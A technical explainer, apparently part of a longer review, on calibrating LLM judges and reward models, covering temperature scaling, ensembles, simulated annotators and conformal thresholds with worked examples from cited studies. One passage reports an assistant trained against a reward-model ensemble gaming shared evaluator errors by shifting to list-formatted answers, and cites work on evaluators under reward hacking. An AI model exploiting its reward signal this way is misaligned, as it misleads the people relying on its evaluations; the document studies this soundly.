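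Isotonic regression fits corrected confidences to held-out outcomes, requiring only that they never fall as raw confidence rises. It sorts the held-out pairs by raw confidence and starts with each pair's outcome, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, as its estimate. Wherever an estimate is lower than the one before it, the method merges the two into their average, repeating until no estimate is lower than the previous one. Suppose four equally large groups of labels have raw confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and are right 55%, 70%, 60% and 85% of the time. The middle two are out of order, so both become 0.65, and the corrected values are 0.55, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.85. Isotonic regression can follow any rising curve, but it needs more trusted labels than a method with one or two constants, and it gives all the labels it merges the same confidence.

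Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, applied temperature scaling to eight judges, using data from LMArena, a site where users compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The judges graded each answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including factuality and clarity, and the margin s was the difference between the two average grades. Kargi and Salinas write the probability as σ(βs), where β is 1/T and T is the temperature.

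Kargi and Salinas wanted to rate new models that no human has voted on. So for each of 55 models, they fitted β to the human votes on battles that had a winner and did not involve that model, then applied this β to the model's own battles. Leaving a model out changed β by at most 0.016. About 50 battles per model, or 2,750 in total, were enough to bring β within roughly 0.05 of its final value.

For the judge Qwen3-32B, β was 0.50, so a 2-point lead in the average grade gave a confidence of 0.73 instead of the uncorrected 0.88. The ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03. The correction works because larger leads are more reliable. On average across the eight judges, agreement with the human vote rose from 53% for the smallest leads to 85% for leads of more than 4 points.

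Among the newer judges in the test, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an ECE of 0.040 after fitting, and two Gemma 4 models had 0.051 and 0.058. Qwen3.5-27B had a higher ECE of 0.102, because its agreement with humans was about 10 points below its confidence at every level. This is odd, since fitting β should balance overconfidence and underconfidence on the battles used for the fit. The paper also reports two different agreement rates for this judge, 60.8% and 74.5%, so the fit and the test may have used different battles. On a more recent LMArena collection, Qwen3.5-27B had an ECE of only 0.040, while the larger Gemma 4 model had 0.091. A good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a judge will be well calibrated on another. All eight judges have open weights, so the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial models.

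### What calibrated labels do for a leaderboard

Kargi and Salinas used the corrected probabilities to estimate Elo ratings, which express Bradley-Terry scores on a scale where a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. When they used the judges' verdicts as plain wins, losses and ties, the ratings put the models in nearly the same order as the human votes did, but were too spread out, with strong models rated too high and weak ones too low. A plain win counts the same whether the grades are 9 to 8 or 8 to 2, so narrow wins over weaker models add up to an exaggerated lead.

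Replacing the verdicts with σ(βs) reduced the average error from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points and left the models' ranking almost unchanged. For two equally strong models, an error of 45.9 points means predicting that one of them has a 57% chance of winning instead of 50%, while an error of 17.9 points means predicting 53%.

This gain is little evidence that the judges' scores identify doubtful labels. Kargi and Salinas also tried giving every winner a probability of 0.75, however large its lead. The average error was 17.5 points, against 17.8 for the score-based probabilities in the same comparison. They chose 0.75 after seeing which constant worked best, which isn't possible for a model without human ratings. Still, nearly all the improvement in the ratings can come from lowering the judge's confidence on every label. Filtering individual labels depends on the rise in agreement from 53% to 85%,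 which a constant probability can't provide.

The judges' ratings still differ from the human ones, so Kargi and Salinas use conformal prediction to put an interval around each judge-based rating. They set aside 27 models with both human and judge-based ratings and divided the gap between each model's two ratings by the standard error of its judge-based rating. For a target of 90%, they took the 26th smallest of the 27 ratios and multiplied it by a new model's standard error to get the distance from its judge-based rating to each end of the interval. If the new model is exchangeable with the 27, the interval contains its human rating at least 90% of the time. The median interval width was 74 to 143 points with the corrected probabilities, depending on the judge, compared with 132 to 261 for plain verdicts. Coverage was 92% to 96%.

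The intervals were much more sensitive to a change of data than β was. For five judges, using the old β on the newer LMArena collection raised the average error only from 23.0 to 23.9 points. Also keeping the old conformal threshold reduced coverage to 71%, compared with the intended 90%. Fitting the threshold to the new data raised coverage to 94% but required human ratings for some of the new models.

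### What one constant cannot repair

Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the confidence values, so a wrong label with a large margin still ranks above a right one with a small margin. If a judge favours answers from its own family of models, lowering β makes it less confident about all answers but doesn't remove the favouritism.

The method also fails when margins contain little information. On ComparIA, a collection of French-language battles, β fell to 0.13 for Qwen3-32B and 0.14 for Qwen3.5-27B. With a β of 0.13, a 2-point lead means a probability of only 0.56. Swapping the order of the answers changed which one Qwen3-32B's grades favoured in 46.8% of the comparisons. Even after the fit, the two judges had ECEs of 0.101 and 0.080. Ranking the models by the judges' corrected probabilities instead of their plain verdicts lowered the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.81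 to 0.58 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.85 to 0.66 for Qwen3.5-27B. Swapping the answers can reveal sensitivity to order without human labels, but checking whether larger leads mean better agreement with people requires human votes.

Fitting the constant also leaves open what the probability should mean. Each LMArena battle has one human vote, so the corrected confidence estimates agreement with a single voter, not with a majority. It also assumes that the voter has a preference, because the fit leaves out ties, which make up about 40% of the human votes. When Kargi and Salinas counted each tie as half a win for each side, β fell to about 0.56 of its former value. At that ratio, Qwen3-32B's 2-point lead would correspond to a confidence of 0.64 instead of 0.73. The higher figure is suitable for predicting which answer a user with a preference would choose, but it overstates how often users would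 prefer that answer outright.

Changing the prompt can also make the constant β useless. When Kargi and Salinas asked three judges for grades from 0 to 1, β was between 4.4 and 4.9, but for grades from 0 to 100 it was about 0.04 to 0.05. A developer who changes the grading scale and keeps the old β would get probabilities far too extreme or far too close to 0.5.

The same constant may also be too high for one kind of prompt and too low for another. Kargi and Salinas fitted a separate constant for each of 13 languages and found little difference in ten. For Czech, with 217 prompts, the separate constant increased the average rating error from 81 to 103 points. For Portuguese, with 285 prompts, it reduced the error by 9 points, which they consider within the range of chance.

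## What does disagreement within an ensemble show?

An ensemble might identify the labels a reward model got wrong, which temperature scaling can't do because it adjusts confidence in all the labels together. A developer trains several reward models that differ in something arbitrary, such as their random initialization, and scores the same pair of responses with each. If they all score the same response higher by a similar margin, the training labels presumably constrained the answer closely. If the margins differ, the labels were compatible with several answers, and the spread of the margins is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This reasoning holds only if the models can make different errors, which depends on how the developer builds them.

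### Five margins for one pair

Suppose five reward models compare the two necklace responses, and their margins in favour of the short one are 0.2, 1.4, 0.8, −0.3 and 0.9. For K members with margins m_k, the ensemble's margin is the mean and its spread is the standard deviation:

m̄ = (1/K) Σ_k m_k

s = √[ Σ_k (m_k − m̄)² / (K − 1) ]

The five margins add up to 3.0, so the mean is 0.6. Their differences from the mean are −0.4, 0.8, 0.2, −0.9 and 0.3, and the squares of these add up to 1.74. Dividing by 4 gives 0.435, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.66. The sigmoid turns the mean margin into a preference confidence of 0.65. The margins two standard deviations below and above the mean are −0.72 and 1.92, which correspond to probabilities of 0.33 and 0.87. The ensemble favours the short response on average, but its interval includes 0.5.

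Some researchers apply the sigmoid before averaging. The members' probabilities are then 0.55, 0.80, 0.69, 0.43 and 0.71, with a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Under the variance split from the first section, only about 8% of the uncertainty about this label is epistemic, and the rest comes from the comparison being close.

The two routes give almost the same confidence here, but the spread of the probabilities also depends on how large the margins are. The sigmoid is steep around 0 and flat at the ends, so members that all strongly favour one response have similar probabilities even if their margins differ. If every margin above were 3 points higher, the spread of the margins would still be 0.66, but the spread of the probabilities would fall from 0.15 to 0.02. A large spread of probabilities can therefore mean that the members disagree, or only that the comparison is close.

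### Ways to build the members

The most direct way to build an ensemble is to train several complete reward models. Each gets its own seed, the number that determines the random initial weights of its new final layer and the order of its training data. The developer can also bootstrap the labels, giving each model a different random sample of them. Each additional model requires more storage and computing time.

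An ensemble takes less storage if its members share one language model and differ only in the head, the last part of the reward model. The head turns the language model's embedding of a response, a list of numbers that represents it, into a score. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten separate reward models based on Gemma-2B, a small language model, take up about 90 GB, while ten heads on one shared copy take up 9.3 GB. Each head has only 2,048 trainable weights, one for each number in the embedding.

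On a large, noisy dataset, the loss for such linear heads has a single minimum, so heads trained long enough on the same labels reach nearly the same weights whatever their seeds. *RewardUQ* instead uses 20 small neural networks as heads, each with two layers of 128 units. It also adds a loss penalty for moving away from the random starting weights, which keeps the heads different from one another.

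LoRA (low-rank adaptation) lets the ensemble members differ throughout the language model. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices for each layer it adapts. Their product adjusts the layer's output. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of rank 16 hold 32,000 weights in total, compared with a million in the layer itself. *RewardUQ* trains eight sets of these matrices, each with its own linear head.

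Dropout can produce an ensemble from a single trained model. It switches off a random part of a network's units, normally only during training. If the developer leaves it on at test time, repeated runs on the same response give different scores, which serve as the ensemble. *RewardUQ* trains a language model with DPO, applies 20 random dropout masks just before the final layer, and uses the DPO formula to compute a reward for each mask.

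The Bayesian linear head is a cheaper relative of these ensembles. It has one head, whose score is θᵀz for weights θ and embedding z, and it replaces the members with a probability distribution over the weights. Before training, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. After training, the method approximates the distribution by a normal curve around the best-fitting weights, and the uncertainty of a score follows from the matrix H:

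H = λI + Σ_i d_i d_iᵀ, where d_i = z_i(chosen) − z_i(rejected)

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

Suppose λ is 1 and the dataset contains 99 pairs whose embeddings all differ only in the same feature, by one unit. The uncertainty about that feature's weight falls from 1 to 1/√100, or 0.1. The uncertainty stays at 1 for any feature in which no pair differs, so responses unlike those in the training data get wide intervals.

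In the full formula, pairs with predicted probabilities near 0.5 get more weight. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in omitting these weights, because they would require recomputing the whole sum whenever θ changes. Without them, H does not depend on the labels, because reversing a label changes the sign of d_i but not the product d_i d_iᵀ. The uncertainty therefore reflects where the data are sparse, but not whether annotators disagree.

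### The constant that margins hide

Adding the same number to the scores of both responses doesn't change the margin between them, so a reward model's training loss doesn't determine that number. One ensemble member may score two responses at 1.8 and 1.0, and another at 101.8 and 101.0. Both margins are 0.8, so the members agree completely about the pair, but the standard deviation of their scores for either response is 71. The added number can also vary from prompt to prompt, so subtracting one fixed number from each member's scores doesn't remove it.

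The next table gives raw scores that would produce the five margins from the necklace example.

| Member | Short response | Long response | Margin | Scores after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.10 and −0.10 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 0.70 and −0.70 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.40 and −0.40 |
| 4 | −3.3 | −3.0 | −0.3 | −0.15 and 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 and −0.45 |

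The raw scores have standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.7, about four times that of the margins. This matters for methods that compute uncertainty separately for each response, as *RewardUQ* does. It takes each response's mean score r and standard deviation u, and sets bounds at r ± βu, where β is a constant. The upper bound on the probability that A beats B then combines the highest plausible score for A with the lowest plausible score for B:

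upper = σ( [r(A) + βu(A)] − [r(B) − βu(B)] )

With β at 2, the raw scores in the table give bounds of 0.00003 and 0.99999, which say nothing about the pair.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that the constants also distort ensembles that use the lowest or the median score. In the table, member 4 gives both responses their lowest score because it has the lowest constant. An ensemble that uses the lowest score would therefore prefer the long response, as member 4 does, although the other four members prefer the short one.

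Their remedy is a penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards 0. Added to the usual loss, it gives

loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r) + γ (r_c + r_r)²

where r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and γ is a small positive number. The penalty doesn't favour any particular margin, because shifting both scores by the same amount can always bring their sum to 0. If the centring were complete, each member's scores would be plus and minus half its margin, as in the last column. Each response would then have a standard deviation of 0.33. The two add up to 0.66, the spread of the margins, and the bounds return to 0.33 and 0.87.

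In practice, the penalty is weak and applies only to training pairs, so scores for new pairs keep some of their constants. *RewardUQ* calls the step crucial, but the best settings it found had a γ of 0 for three of the ten starting models in its head ensembles. A developer who only needs confidence in a preference can avoid the problem by computing the standard deviation of the margins directly.

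### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ* tested the head ensemble, the LoRA ensemble, test-time dropout and the Bayesian linear head under the same conditions. It started from Qwen3, a family of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA and dropout tests stopped at 4 billion parameters because those methods need more compute.

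*RewardUQ* searched for settings using UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 training pairs and 1,000 validation pairs. It then repeated the training on Skywork's own dataset of 77,000 pairs and on the 273,000 pairs used for the Tulu 3 language model. The final tests all used RewardBench.

To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the score intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Write T and F for the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF for the numbers of confident ones among them. The ranking score is

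RS = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 pairs correctly and is confident about 50 of the correct labels and 4 of the wrong ones. Its score is 50/84 − 4/36, or 0.48. A model with the same labels would score 0.40 if it were confident about all of them and 0 if it were confident about none.

No method was best in every setting, and the choice of starting model affected the results most. The head ensemble and the Bayesian linear head use the language model's embedding unchanged, so they depend on its quality. They did much better with the Skywork models, which had already been trained to judge responses. With the general Qwen3 models, they fell behind LoRA and dropout, which also adjust the language model. The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings but scored below the head ensemble when both were trained on UltraFeedback. Gains shrank as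 models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to larger models being more overconfident.

The Skywork models led to more accurate predictions and a better balance between confidently right and confidently wrong ones. But if such a model learned a mistake from the 26 million earlier pairs, all 20 heads have it too. Their spread reflects only uncertainty about the heads, so a narrow spread can't rule out a mistake in the shared part.

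### What a low bound error means

For Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, all four methods had an ECE below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01. The smaller model's probabilities clustered around 0.5, and where they didn't, they were slightly overconfident. The bound error groups pairs by their upper bounds and adds up the gaps where the observed frequency exceeds the bound:

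bound error = Σ_b (n_b / n) × max(freq(b) − upper(b), 0)

Here upper(b) is the average upper bound in bin b. If the upper bounds in a bin average 0.87, the bin adds nothing when the first response wins 75% of the time, and the gap is 0.05 when it wins 92% of the time. On the doubled set of pairs, the lower bounds give the same result.

The bound error penalizes intervals that are too narrow but not those that are too wide. A method that gave every pair an interval from 0 to 1 would have a bound error of 0. A low value therefore shows that the intervals were wide enough on average, but not that they were useful. The ranking score partly makes up for this, because such wide intervals always overlap and score 0.

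For comparison, a model with no uncertainty estimate has an upper bound equal to its stated probability. Its bound error on the doubled set is half its ECE, because each underestimate for one order of a pair is matched by an equal overestimate for the other. Such a model with an ECE of 0.08 would therefore have a bound error of 0.04. Across *RewardUQ*'s experiments, ECE was typically below 0.10 and bound error below 0.04, though bound error rose sharply for the head ensemble on Qwen3-32B. So a bound error near 0.04 is little evidence that the intervals helped.

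The values below 0.01 are better evidence, though they are partly a result of selection, because *RewardUQ* only considered settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 and a bound error of at most 0.01 on UltraFeedback's validation pairs. The bound error also stayed below 0.01 on RewardBench, which suggests that the interval widths carried over to new data, at least for these two models.

### When the members share their mistakes

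An ensemble's average can be well calibrated while its spread gives little information about its errors. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found this with models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons of summaries. Every member started from the same language model, pretrained only to predict text, and got its own random final layer. For each member, a coin flip decided whether each comparison counted double or not at all. The average probabilities were close to the observed frequencies, and closer in larger models.

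Testing the spread required a known true probability for every pair, which single human labels don't provide. Gleave and Irving therefore trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its probabilities as the truth and drew new labels from them. They trained ensembles on some of these labels, then ranked the test pairs by the variance of the members' probabilities and again by the distance between the ensemble's prediction and the true probability. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42, so the spread explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. The coin flips made no significant difference.

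Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. They conjectured a trade-off, since staying close to the pretrained model saves labels but leaves the members little room to differ. A simple calculation shows the effect of such similarity. Suppose each member's margin has an error with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. With K members, the expected values are:

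variance among the members = 1 − ρ

variance of the average's error = ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

The table gives the square roots of these values.

| Correlation between members' errors | Spread among members | Error of the average, 5 members | Error of the average, 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

As the correlation rises, the members agree more closely while their average gets worse. At a correlation of 0.8, the spread is half the actual error, and going from 5 to 50 members barely helps. The spread could still rank pairs well if the shared errors tended to be large where the members disagreed, but the correlation of 0.36 suggests this was only weakly true.

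Eisenstein and colleagues tested the suspicion about pretraining. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their seed, which also determined the sample of text each one saw. They then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, again with different seeds. At each size, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar pairs. For summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

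When a reward model chose the best of several new responses, models from the same pretraining run rated its choice more highly than models from other runs did, so they shared some of its overestimates. The gap persisted in the larger models. Given the same 16 responses, two models from different runs chose different ones as best more than half the time. Separate pretraining therefore makes an ensemble more diverse, but it takes far more compute than changing the seed of the final training stage.

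Even separately pretrained ensemble members shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble of five, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about half. In the preference data, lists made up only about 8% of the chosen responses and a similar share of the rejected ones. Training against any one of three members alone led to the same rise. Such an ensemble could confidently prefer a poor list to a good plain answer, with very little spread among its members.

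Earlier research had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty reasonably well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues think the same happened here, with every reward model extrapolating in the same wrong direction. They expect test-time dropout to have this fault too, and recommend methods that account for distance from the training data. The Bayesian linear head does this to some extent, but only for differences that its embedding represents. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence about kinds of response missing from the training data.

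Panels of LLM judges have the same problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that judges with related data, architectures and preference signals can share errors, and cites work by Chen showing that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of comparisons, and any two are wrong together on 4%, each pair of judges looks independent, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But all three could be wrong together on anywhere from 0 to 4% of comparisons, compared with 0.8% under full independence. Anyone who relies on unanimous verdicts needs to measure that share directly, using trusted labels.

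### Newer evidence on the spread

Disagreement within an ensemble can help somewhat in finding errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (October 2026) trained five preference models on UltraFeedback comparisons, including some produced by an adversary, and used another model as an oracle to label them. On held-out prompts, the ensemble agreed with the oracle on 92.0% of the tenth of pairs with the lowest variance and 59.4% of the tenth with the highest, and agreement fell steadily as variance rose. The variance had an AUROC of 0.67 for finding errors.

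Dropping the pairs with the most variance would therefore remove many of the ensemble's errors. But the result doesn't show that disagreement adds information beyond the average probability. If the variance was calculated from the members' probabilities, as in Gleave and Irving's test, it tends to be largest for close comparisons, where errors are common anyway. A fairer test would group pairs with similar average probabilities and check whether the ensemble is wrong more often where its members disagree. The labels also came from one model, which is likely to be more consistent than a crowd of annotators.

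Other researchers have tried to make the members more diverse. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), which trains drones, resets the worst members before each round of retraining to keep the ensemble from drifting towards identical predictions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trained up to eight reward models from Llama-3-8B so that their combined preferences would match the split among annotators. The ensemble matched the vote shares better than any single reward model that always sides with the majority could, though adding members beyond about six helped little. The members also picked visibly different responses as the best.

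If the members of that last ensemble disagree widely, for example by splitting five to three over the necklace responses, they may instead be reproducing a real division among annotators, which more labels would not remove.

### An ensemble of prompts

An LLM judge can form an ensemble without any training if the developer varies its prompt. Jung and colleagues call their version Simulated Annotators. They take five human annotators and put five examples of each one's preferences into a separate prompt. The judge compares the same two responses once with each prompt, and its confidence is the higher of the two average probabilities:

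c = max_y (1/N) Σ_j p(y | pair, examples from annotator j)

Here y is one of the two possible verdicts and N is the number of simulated annotators. If the five prompts give response A probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.84. Without the last prompt, the confidence would be about 0.95.

For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, this reduced the ECE from 0.217 to 0.095. Weaker judges improved more, from 0.293 to 0.058 for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 0.374 to 0.075 for Mistral-7B. To test whether the annotators' preferences caused the improvement, Jung and colleagues also ran GPT-4-turbo with random labels on the examples, and with labels showing the majority's choice.

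| Prompts for GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval | Picks that are right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt without examples | 72.4% | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Five prompts, random labels | 72.0% | 0.113 | 0.705 |
| Five prompts, majority labels | 73.0% | 0.106 | 0.718 |
| Five prompts, individual annotators' labels | 73.4% | 0.095 | 0.723 |

Examples with random labels produced 85% of the reduction in ECE achieved with the annotators' real labels. On the TL;DR summaries they produced about 75%, where ECE was 0.196 with the single prompt, 0.079 with random labels and 0.039 with the individual annotators' labels. So the real preferences contributed something, but most of the gain didn't depend on them. Averaging over varied prompts pulls extreme probabilities towards 0.5, which improves the calibration of an overconfident judge. The random labels may also have made the judge less sure within each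 prompt, and this comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

Jung and colleagues also varied the number of simulated annotators on Chatbot Arena, using a series of judges that passed difficult pairs on to stronger models. At a target of 85% agreement with humans, the acceptance rate was 60.9% with one simulated annotator and 63.2% with five, but using five cost more than four times as much. At least for this purpose, one prompt with examples did nearly as well as the ensemble.

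Badshah and colleagues later tested a version of the method on two Qwen2.5 judges. The table compares it with the token probability from a single prompt.

| Judge | Benchmark | ECE, token probability | ECE, simulated annotators | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench | 0.239 | 0.174 | 0.658 | 0.594 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench | 0.210 | 0.103 | 0.727 | 0.689 |
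| Qwen2.5-7B | Chatbot Arena | 0.218 | 0.158 | 0.709 | 0.646 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MT-Bench | 0.234 | 0.182 | 0.704 | 0.600 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | RewardBench | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.739 | 0.627 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chatbot Arena | 0.207 | 0.176 | 0.697 | 0.608 |

The simulated annotators lowered the ECE but also the AUROC in all six cases, so a developer who wanted to drop the most doubtful labels would have done better with the single prompt.

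Part of the reason may be that this version counts votes instead of averaging probabilities. Five votes allow only three confidence values, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 give a confidence of 0.8, and so do 0.55, 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.49, although their averages are 0.84 and 0.52. Many right and wrong labels then share the same confidence, which lowers AUROC. The results are a reason to be cautious about vote counting, but they don't show how well the original method would rank these judges' labels. Averaging the token probability over both response orders had a higher AUROC than the votes in all six cases, and it needed two runs of the judge per pair instead of five.

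## How does conformal prediction guarantee an error rate for accepted labels?

A confidence threshold of 0.9 can leave well over 10% of the accepted labels wrong, as it did for Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench. Temperature scaling and ensembles can improve calibration, but neither limits this error rate. Conformal prediction limits it by fitting a threshold to a calibration set, a held-out collection of pairs with trusted labels. The method works even if the confidence values are badly calibrated, because it uses only their order. But it assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration pairs together with the new ones would not change their joint distribution.

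### A set of labels for each pair

The basic version, split conformal prediction, gives each new pair a set of labels instead of a single one. The developer first computes a score for every calibration pair, equal to 1 minus the probability that the judge gave to the right label. A high score means that the judge favoured the wrong response. The developer then sorts the n scores and picks a cutoff q:

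q = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score

Here α is the share of sets that may miss the right label, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The set for a new pair contains every label with a score of at most q, that is, a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration pairs and an α of 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.7, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.3 to enter the set. If the judge gives response A a probability of 0.95, the set is {A}. If A's probability is 0.6, the set is {A, B}, because B has 0.4. If A's probability is 0.2, the set is {B}. With a cutoff below 0.5, the set can be empty for a close comparison, because neither label reaches the required probability.

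The set contains the right label at least 90% of the time, and this share is called its coverage. Under exchangeability, when the new pair's score is ranked together with the 99 calibration scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is at most q and the set includes the right label.

This 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as new pairs. The cutoff from any one set of 99 calibration pairs is somewhat too high or too low, so the true coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 pairs, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

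### Why 90% coverage can mean 25% wrong labels

A developer who needs one winner can't use a set with both labels. The developer could keep only the pairs whose set has a single label, but the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to that subset. The table shows a possible result for 1,000 new pairs.

| Set | Pairs | Sets with the right label | Sets without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 600 | 600 | 0 |
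| {A} or {B} | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

Coverage is exactly 90%, yet a quarter of the single labels are wrong. A two-label set can't miss, so all the misses fall on the single labels. If no set is empty, their error rate is

error among single labels = (1 − coverage) / (share of sets with a single label)

which is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. A developer who wants at most 10% of the kept labels to be wrong has to control that rate directly. This means finding the lowest confidence threshold λ, and so the highest acceptance rate, at which the error among accepted labels stays below a target α.

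### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Picking the lowest threshold that meets the target on the calibration set is too optimistic. Some thresholds meet it by luck, and a search for the lowest one favours them. Jung and colleagues therefore require a margin of safety. If n calibration labels pass the threshold and k of them are wrong, they compute the highest true error rate R that is still compatible with so few errors:

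R⁺(λ) = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Bin(n, R) is the number of errors among n independent labels that are each wrong with probability R, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low. If α and δ are both 0.1, a threshold with 5 errors among 100 accepted labels has an observed error rate of 5% and a bound of 9.1%, so it passes. With 6 errors, the bound is 10.3% and the threshold fails.

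A developer has to test many thresholds to find a good one, and each test has up to a 10% chance of passing a bad threshold. With dozens of tests, at least one such mistake becomes likely. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this by starting at the strictest threshold, moving down in steps chosen in advance, and stopping at the first failure. The procedure can end on a bad threshold only if it has passed the strictest bad one, and the probability of that is at most δ, however many thresholds follow. The sequence has to start at a threshold that accepts at least 22 calibration labels, because a threshold that accepts fewer fails the test even if all of them are correct.

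At least 90% of calibration sets yield a threshold with a true error rate of at most α, so a developer can have 90% confidence in the threshold from their own set. Split conformal prediction only guarantees the error rate averaged over calibration sets.

### Passing difficult pairs to a stronger judge

Jung and colleagues apply this test to a cascade of judges. The cheapest judge evaluates every pair, and the pairs it rejects go to the next. Each judge gets its own threshold, fitted only on the calibration pairs that earlier judges rejected. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it stays below α if each judge's rate does. With three judges, each test gets a δ of 0.1/3, which limits the total risk of a bad threshold to 0.1. Each judge then needs 33 correct calibration labels, instead of 22, to pass without an error.

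They tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, using their simulated annotators to estimate confidence. Each test used 500 calibration labels and 1,000 random splits into calibration and test pairs. The target was 90% agreement with the majority of annotators on the TL;DR summaries, and 85% agreement with a single human label on Chatbot Arena.

| Method | TL;DR: acceptance rate | TL;DR: runs that met the target | Chatbot Arena: acceptance rate | Chatbot Arena: runs that met the target |
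|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, all verdicts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence at or above the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, lowest threshold that met the target in calibration | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with fixed-sequence testing | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The third method met its target in about half the runs, which is expected when a threshold's observed error is just below the limit. The cascade met the target in about 91% of runs, close to the guaranteed minimum of 90%. It used GPT-4-turbo for only 43.5% of the accepted labels on TL;DR and 17.5% on Chatbot Arena.

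The acceptance rates are harder to compare. With the less cautious third method, Mistral-7B alone accepted 5.6% of the TL;DR pairs, but as the first judge in the cascade it accepted about 16%. The cascade's stricter test can't accept more labels from the same confidence values, so the simpler methods probably used a different confidence measure. The 42% for the plain threshold is also surprisingly high. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the majority on at most 78.8% of TL;DR pairs in the paper's other tests. Even if every rejected label had been wrong, agreement among the 89.6% it accepted would have been only 88%. The Chatbot Arena results don't have this problem, and they show a larger advantage for the test.

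A guarantee also makes weak judges usable. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with humans on 77.8% of pairs when it judged all of them. A cascade of Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8×7B and GPT-3.5 met a target of 80% agreement in 90.8% of runs, accepted 68.3% of the pairs and cost about an eighth as much. A weaker judge has to reject more labels to meet the same target, but the labels it accepts are just as reliable.

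People tend to disagree more about the rejected pairs. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new annotations for each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority on accepted pairs and 82% did on rejected ones. Accepted and rejected pairs did not differ significantly in the relative length of their responses or in how many words the responses shared.

### A looser rule for the average

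SCOPE, the method of Badshah and colleagues, drops the margin of safety and aims only for the right error rate on average. Its confidence is the token probability averaged over both response orders. The threshold must satisfy

Σ (E_i − α) ≤ −1

where the sum runs over the accepted calibration labels, and E_i is 1 if label i is wrong and 0 if it is right. At an α of 0.1, each correct label adds −0.1 and each wrong one adds 0.9. Ten correct labels are therefore enough, and one error has to be offset by nine more correct ones. The rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary error to those observed and requiring that the resulting error rate be at most α. SCOPE picks the lowest confidence threshold that satisfies it.

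The next table shows how many accepted calibration labels each rule needs for a 10% target, with a δ of 0.1 for the binomial test.

| Wrong labels among those accepted | Labels needed, SCOPE | Labels needed, binomial test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 22 |
| 1 | 20 | 38 |
| 5 | 60 | 91 |

Badshah and colleagues used 1,000 calibration pairs and 1,000 test pairs from each benchmark and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. With a target error rate of 10%, the average error was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all twelve combinations of judge and benchmark, but the acceptance rate varied much more.

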